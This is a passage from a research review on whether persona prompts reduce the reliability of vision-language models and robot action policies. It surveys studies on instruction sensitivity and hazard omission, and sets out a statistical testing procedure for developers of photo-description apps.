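Suppose that the request is to block a door. The language model gives pushing the table a score of 0.5 and pushing a chair 0.3, but the robot would succeed with the table only 20% of the time and with the chair 90% of the time. The products are 0.10 and 0.27, so the robot pushes the chair. (These numbers are invented.)

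Suppose a security persona raises the table's usefulness score to 0.8 and lowers the chair's to 0.1. The products become 0.16 and 0.09, so the robot chooses the table, which it will probably fail to move. The success estimate limits the influence of the words but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't protect against easy but harmful actions, such as blocking a fire exit with a light chair.

Much current research instead uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and produce the robot's movements directly. Wulff (2026) explains in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that they have no separate part for connecting words to objects and rely on the VLM they are built on to do this. A VLA of this kind writes no list of objects for a persona to change, so the text that could affect its behavior is the instruction.

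### What a particular body can do

A robot needs to choose actions that suit its own body, and an assistant for a wheelchair user needs to know what that user can do. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of knowledge with A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about pictures. Some concern affordances that depend on the individual. For example, a stroller can seat an infant but not an adult.

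A question can have several correct options, and the model isn't told how many. It gets credit only if it selects every correct option and no others. On the questions about individuals, the best of 17 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 12%. People scored between 76% and 82%.

The strict scoring makes the models look worse than they are, since one wrong option makes the whole question count as wrong. But the gap between models and humans is also wide on a more lenient measure that scores each option separately. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Pro judged about 60% of the options correctly, compared with 52% for random guessing and 93% for the best human result.

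The A4Bench team deliberately made the questions hard by revising them until a model got them wrong. The tested models date from early 2025 and had to answer with letters alone, so current models that reason before answering may do much better. A4Bench didn't test personas, but if a model can't identify which objects a wheelchair user can reach, adding "You are a wheelchair user" to the prompt is unlikely to fix that.

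### Robots that ignore their instructions

A persona can change a robot's behavior only if the robot responds to text, and several vision-language-action models barely do. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions completed 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, while the same kind of model trained with instructions completed 47.8%. The test scenes were so similar to those in training that the image alone usually revealed the task.

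The clearest demonstration comes from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which reports 21,350 simulated attempts at tasks from LIBERO, a common set of robotics tests. Most used OpenVLA-OFT, a policy, which is the model that chooses a robot's movements. In one part of LIBERO, the layout of the objects reveals the task, and a version of the policy trained on all parts succeeded there 100% of the time, even with unreadable instructions.

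In another part, the same scene allows ten different tasks, so only the instruction can identify the right one. Success there fell to 10%, the rate expected from a robot that always does the same one of the ten tasks. With unreadable instructions, the policy did fall back on a default, such as turning on the stove.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports somewhat different results for OpenVLA-OFT. With blank instructions, performance again stayed about the same where the layout revealed the task, but the only significant drop was on long tasks. It's unclear why the scene with ten tasks did not cause a similar collapse. Blank and unreadable instructions may affect the policy differently, or the two studies may have used different versions of it.

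A robot that ignores the text of its instructions can be dangerous when the instruction is to stop. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a robot policy called π0.5 was told not to perform a task and performed it in 29 of 30 attempts. With the normal instruction, it succeeded in 26 of 30. The difference could be chance, so "do not" seems to have had no effect.

π0.5 does use some of the text. In the same study, removing the instruction lowered its success from 91% to 32% where the layout identified the task, and from 93% to 6% where it did not. Linear probes could also tell from the internal states of the policies which type of prompt they had received, with over 99% accuracy, even though the prompt often had little effect on what the robot did.

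Some policies don't check the image either. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given random letters as an instruction picked up the salad dressing with nearly the same movement as before. When researchers removed the target object, the robot still reached for it and closed its gripper on air. A more accurate description of the scene would not help such a robot, because it repeats a movement it has memorized.

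*LA4VLA* (2026) reports a related weakness, in which a robot seemed to follow instructions but depended on the images that normally came with them. Opposite instructions produced clearly different movements when each came with its usual image, but the movements hardly differed without the image.

### Robots that depend on the exact words

Other policies have the opposite fault. They fail when the wording changes but the task stays the same. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) tested how robots handle an object after it was made heavier and renamed in the instruction to signal the extra weight. The success rate of SmolVLA, a small policy, fell from 71% to 12%, and that of OpenVLA, an older relative of OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 81% to 49%.

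Rewording the object's name without changing the object caused most of the drop in success. The extra weight lowered success by at most another eight percentage points, so SmolVLA's success with the new name alone was no higher than 20%. For π0.5 and one other policy, success stayed within five points of the original rate throughout.

Wulff found similar stability in π0.5 and in GR00T N1.7. He copied internal values from a run with one instruction into a run with another and measured how much the movement changed. Abstract rephrasing had relatively little effect, while removing the instruction or changing a direction had a large one. Robots should mostly behave this way, but naming an object that wasn't there also had little effect, when the right response would be to stop or ask.

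A robot can score lower because it followed a changed instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested four policies by replacing either a noun in the instruction or the whole sentence, but still counted only the original task as a success. Random sentences lowered success for all four, and on LIBERO, replacing a noun generally lowered it less. If the new noun names another object in the scene, a robot that followed the instruction would go to that object and count as a failure, while one that ignored the change would count as a success. A stable score can therefore mean that a policy understands paraphrases or that it ignores the instruction.

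None of these experiments gave a robot a persona. A policy that ignores "do not" might also ignore "You are a careful nurse", and one that fails when an object has a new name might fail simply because a persona adds unfamiliar words, but both are guesses. For robots with a separate planner, the evidence covers only parts of the process. No robot acted on the object lists in Farzulla's experiments, and the robot experiments measured only how changed instructions affect success, mostly in simulation. A persona could plausibly cause a failed or harmful action, but this is still an inference from separate experiments.

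## How to test whether a persona makes a deployed model less reliable

Suppose a developer wants to add "You are a building safety inspector" to the prompt of an app that describes photographs for blind users. The developer can't tell from published studies whether that line will make the app miss more steps and loose cables, because none of them tested the app's model and prompt on the photographs its users take. The developer has to run a test, and must first decide what "less reliable" means.

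### Repeatability, accuracy and responsiveness

Repeatability means the same prompt and image give the same answer every time. Accuracy means the answer fits the image. Appropriate responsiveness means the answer changes when the user's needs change. A model can have any one of these without the other two, as three invented models illustrate. Each receives a photograph of a hallway with coat hooks on the wall and a cable across the floor, first from someone looking for a coat and then from someone who uses a walker.

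| What the model writes | Property it has |
|---|---|
| "An empty hallway", every time and for both people | Repeatability |
| One true sentence, picked at random from the hooks, the cable and the wallpaper, whoever is asking | Accuracy |
| Something about coats for the first person and about the floor for the second, with details that vary between runs and are mostly wrong | Responsiveness |

Rerunning one prompt tests only whether a model's results are repeatable, so it can miss how much they depend on the prompt's wording or structure. When Ismithdeen and colleagues ran open models three times on the same benchmark, the standard deviation in accuracy was under 0.3 percentage points, but changing the prompt's wording or structure moved accuracy by up to 15% for some models.

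A model can also be consistent because it ignores the image. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) reworded yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and found that nine models changed between 3% and 37% of their answers. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B changed 9.4% and the smaller MedGemma-4B changed 18.2%. But when a blank gray image replaced the X-ray, the larger model kept 85% of its answers, and the smaller one kept 66%. (On a filtered set of paraphrases, the smaller model changed fewer answers than the larger one, 6.7% against 10.6%.) A developer can run the same check by sending the persona prompt with a blank image, because any hazard the model then reports must come from the prompt.

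*PARC* (2025) reports that models that are unreliable on altered prompts also tend to be inconsistent on them. But the exceptions can be extreme. In *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2025) got Qwen2-VL to give consistent answers 99% of the time across restyled versions of the same photograph, while its accuracy was about 23%.

Responsiveness needs a separate test that includes both persona changes that should affect the output and ones that should not. Luz de Araujo and colleagues set three criteria for personas: expertise should help, relevant attributes should have an effect, and irrelevant ones should have none. For example, the app should mention the cable sooner to someone with a walker, but the persona's favorite color should make no difference. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies a similar distinction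 to models that score how well a caption matches an image. It compares paraphrased captions with captions whose meaning has changed, and finds differences between models that ordinary benchmarks do not reveal.

### What a persona may change

These properties conflict when applied to a whole description, because a description that responds to the persona can't also stay the same for everyone. Applying them to different parts of the content avoids the conflict. The persona should not affect whether the model reports an object as present, what it gives as the text on a label, or whether it reports a hazard, but it may affect the order of the objects, the emphasis and the suggested uses. Users can put up with an odd order, but a blind user who isn't told about a step has no reason to ask about it.

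One could object that description and judgements of relevance can't be separated so cleanly. Any description of reasonable length leaves out almost everything in the photograph, so choosing what to include already means judging what is relevant. Whether something is a hazard also depends on the person as well as the scene, since a raised threshold that most walkers barely notice can stop a wheelchair. And a model that leaves something out under a narrow role may be doing what the prompt requested.

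Kwan Soo Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested how much models leave out when given a narrow request. The first experiment used 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped around a lung. When the prompt asked for all significant findings, four models reported the second finding almost every time. When the prompt asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second finding in 8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

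The second experiment used medical images with an object added, such as a yellow star. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. The models tested are older, and the gap varied widely across the seven in the whole study. One flagship model reliably reported dangers it had not been asked about.

Shin answers the objection by arguing that the omission comes from following instructions, in people as well as in models. In the well-known experiment where viewers counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit, the viewers were also doing as they were told. This comparison doesn't show that the model made a mistake. When told to report only the nodule, all four models left out the second finding every time, as instructed. But a request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid reporting other findings, and few doctors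 would want it to.

Whoever is responsible for the task can list in advance the facts that every answer must contain, without settling what is relevant in general. A hospital can require answers to report any air around the lung, and the maker of a photo-description app can require them to mention steps, cables and wet floors. The app's list should cover every kind of user it serves, so it should include a raised door threshold even when the persona is an adult who can walk.

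The reply is weak because much of the harm comes from hazards nobody specified, as Shin's article also stresses. It helps to have people label anything in the photograph that could hurt someone, without a checklist and before they know which personas the test will use.

### The test

1. Collect photographs like those the product will receive, and have people label the required facts in each. Include some with no hazard, because a model that always warns of danger would otherwise look perfect.
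2. Write a neutral prompt and a persona prompt that ask the same question, and at least one paraphrase of each.
3. Run every prompt on every photograph with the same set of seeds.
4. Count missing answers for each prompt before comparing content.
5. Score omissions and false statements separately, with scorers who don't know which prompt produced the answer.
6. Compare the prompts photograph by photograph, against a margin chosen before the first run.

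The paraphrases in step 2 need a human check. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used one language model to reword robot instructions and another to filter the results. A team member then judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases they had used (32%) changed the task. Paraphrases that change the task inflate the wording baseline and can hide a real persona effect.

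Step 3 gives every prompt the same number of runs because very unequal run counts weakened the no-persona comparison in *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*.

A few missing answers can force a study to exclude much more data. Farzulla had to exclude 11 of the 48 photographs for Qwen because 11 of 768 answers were unusable. A second analysis that used every available pair kept all 48 photographs and gave a persona effect of 0.0117 instead of 0.0146. Reporting both analyses shows whether the exclusions matter. Hedged answers should have their own category. *PSF-Med* excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of responses as unreadable, many of them because the model wrote something like "possibly", which may be the best answer to an unclear image.

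For step 5, *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) offers two simple scores designed for driving scenes. The critical omission rate is the share of images whose description leaves out at least one safety-critical object. The hallucination rate is the share of objects in a description that are not in the image, averaged over images. If a description lists five objects and one isn't in the image, it scores 0.2. An image counts the same toward the omission rate whether its description misses one hazard out of three or all three, so counting individual missed hazards is also useful.

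*Two Causes, Not One* (2025) argues that omissions and inventions can also have different causes. In its example, a model reports that there is no spoon in a picture of someone holding one, although its attention was on the spoon. A fix for one kind of error may therefore do nothing for the other.

Models will omit some details under any prompt. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) had five models list every visible part of an object, and they left out a given part 10% to 14% of the time. When the researchers edited the part out of the picture, the models still listed it in 20% to 49% of cases. A hazard missing from the persona's description is therefore evidence against the persona only if the model reports that hazard more often under the neutral prompt.

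### An invented case

Suppose the developer tests 200 photographs with one hazard each, and the model answers every request. It misses 8 hazards with the neutral prompt, 10 with a paraphrase of that prompt and 24 with the persona. All the numbers in this case are made up.

The persona's net effect is (24 − 8) / 200, or 8 percentage points. The paraphrase's net effect is (10 − 8) / 200, or 1 percentage point. The persona's effect is therefore 7 percentage points larger than the effect of rewording.

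To see whether chance could explain the 8 points, the developer needs to know which hazards the model missed.

| | Persona: mentioned | Persona: missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral: mentioned** | 174 | 18 |
| **Neutral: missed** | 2 | 6 |

The 180 photographs on which the prompts agree don't help to choose between them. An exact McNemar test uses only the other 20. If the persona made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2, in either direction, is

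p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0004

where 1, 20 and 190 are the numbers of ways to choose zero, one or two photographs out of 20. Chance is a poor explanation here. The totals of 24 and 8 alone would not have given this answer. If the persona had missed the same 8 hazards and 16 more, p would be about 0.00003, and if the two prompts had missed entirely different hazards, it would be about 0.007.

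This p-value applies only to the 8 points. To test the 7-point excess, the developer has to compare the persona with the paraphrase in the same way. If 17 hazards are missing only with the persona and 3 only with the paraphrase, p is about 0.003. One paraphrase is also a weak baseline. When Li and colleagues accidentally repeated a baseline run, a robot's success rate changed by 2 points with nothing altered, so a second neutral run is worth doing.

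If the developer runs each prompt with four seeds, each prompt has 800 answers but still only 200 photographs, and each photograph should count once. In Yoonho Shin's web-page experiments, 34 effects were statistically significant when every pair of answers counted separately, but only 25 when the analysis used one average for each of the eight pages.

Even if the persona caused no new omissions in 200 photographs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, since a rate of 1.5% would produce none in 200 about one time in twenty. That rate may be acceptable for a cooking app but not for an app that guides people across streets.

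### Separating the facts from the persona

A developer who finds an effect like this one can have the model describe the scene neutrally first and add the persona in a second request. Lai and Huang's two-step method similarly kept false text out of the first step. Splitting the task may reduce accuracy only slightly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, had four models describe images without seeing the question and then answer from their own descriptions alone. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model, but an average can hide larger losses on small details such as a loose cable. The team did not use personas, so the benefit of describing the scene before adding one is still a guess.

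The order of answer and explanation within a single response may also matter. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three cases in which a model was right about an image when it answered before explaining, but wrong when it reasoned first. In one, it rejected a correct statement about a dish because it relied on what is typical of the cuisine instead of what was on the plate. Three selected cases are weak evidence, but reasoning at length in character could plausibly have the same effect.

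Asking about the required facts separately is more direct. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three models answer a question about the dangerous detail correctly but still judge the situation safe. An app could ask "Is there a step?" in a request without the persona and add the answer to the response produced with the persona. The question should not assume the step exists, because models readily describe baseball caps that aren't there. Each required fact needs its own question, and the questions cover only known hazards.

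For the rest, Kwan Soo Shin tried a second, open-ended request for anything important the first answer had left out. In a trial with 24 scenarios, this restored every omitted finding. With so few scenarios, a 10% failure rate could have gone unnoticed.

### Combining several prompts

Running several prompts and taking the most common answer is less safe than it sounds. Li and colleagues tested this approach on OpenVLA, a robot policy trained on one fixed wording per task. They queried it with several wordings and executed the action closest to all the others.

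| Source of the action | Success |
|---|---|
| The training instruction | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase | 47.6% |
| Three paraphrases combined | 53.2% |
| Three paraphrases and the training instruction combined | 68.8% |

Adding paraphrases to the training instruction thus cost 16.8 points. The team explains this by splitting each action's error into a bias bₖ, which comes from the wording, and random noise. For the average of K actions, the expected squared error is

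‖average of the bₖ‖² + (average noise variance) / K

Adding prompts shrinks the second term, but it shrinks the first only if the prompts' biases cancel, and here they mostly did not. Combining five wordings of the same persona should have the same problem. If the inspector role makes the model ignore cables, all five versions may leave out the cable, and the majority vote would then leave it out too. Running four prompts also took 2.98 times as long as running one, even when they were processed together.

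Combining outputs from several prompts can still help with other goals. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that averaging OpenVLA's confidence over rephrasings brought it closer to the model's actual success rate. Instead of taking a vote, the app could report every hazard that the model mentions under either the neutral or the persona prompt. In the invented case, the app would then miss only the 6 hazards that the model missed under both prompts, but the user would also hear the false warnings from both.

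### Making answers more consistent

Other methods change the question or the model so that rewording matters less. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan tried two such methods on MedGemma-4B, putting every question into a fixed template and switching off one internal feature that responds to phrasing. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned a small set of added weights. Chou and colleagues adjusted Qwen2-VL's weights for each question during use, to make its answers to several rewordings more consistent.

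| Method | Inconsistent answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question template | 15.6% → 12.4% | 78.2% → 77.6% |
| Switching off one feature | 15.6% → 10.8% | 78.2% → 76.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 14.6% → 4.4% | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| Adjusting weights for each question | 34.2% → 6.4% | 66.7% → 72.1% |

The studies used different questions and definitions of inconsistency, so comparing the rows doesn't show which method works best. Only the template works without access to the model's weights, so the others can't be used with most commercial models. Chou and colleagues' method also slows every answer because the model has to process each question several times.

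Training a model only for consistency is risky. When Sadanandan and Behzadan rewarded only agreement between paraphrases, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which is perfectly consistent but no better than chance. They had to reward correct answers as well. Even then, results on one hospital's images may not hold for another's. In *PSF-Med*, a version of MedGemma-4B fine-tuned in all its layers changed its answers least often on American X-rays, at 3.3%. On Spanish X-rays, its accuracy was 40.0%, compared with 59.0% for the original model.

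None of these experiments varied a persona, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to make text models less sensitive to irrelevant persona details. Their methods helped the most capable models but often failed on smaller ones.

Yoonho Shin's work offers a way to keep the model's response to relevant traits while reducing its response to irrelevant ones. A separate image encoder finds the parts of a web page that match the persona's interests and marks them on the screenshot. The marks increased the gap in viewing time between people who like a subject and people who dislike it by 1 to 7 percentage points, while the written note about the persona increased it by 11 to 29. But changing an irrelevant trait, such as a liking for knitting, had a detectable effect in only 1 of 15 tests with the marks, compared with 12 of 15 with the note. The method depends on the encoder, which mostly failed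 to find the sections on technology.
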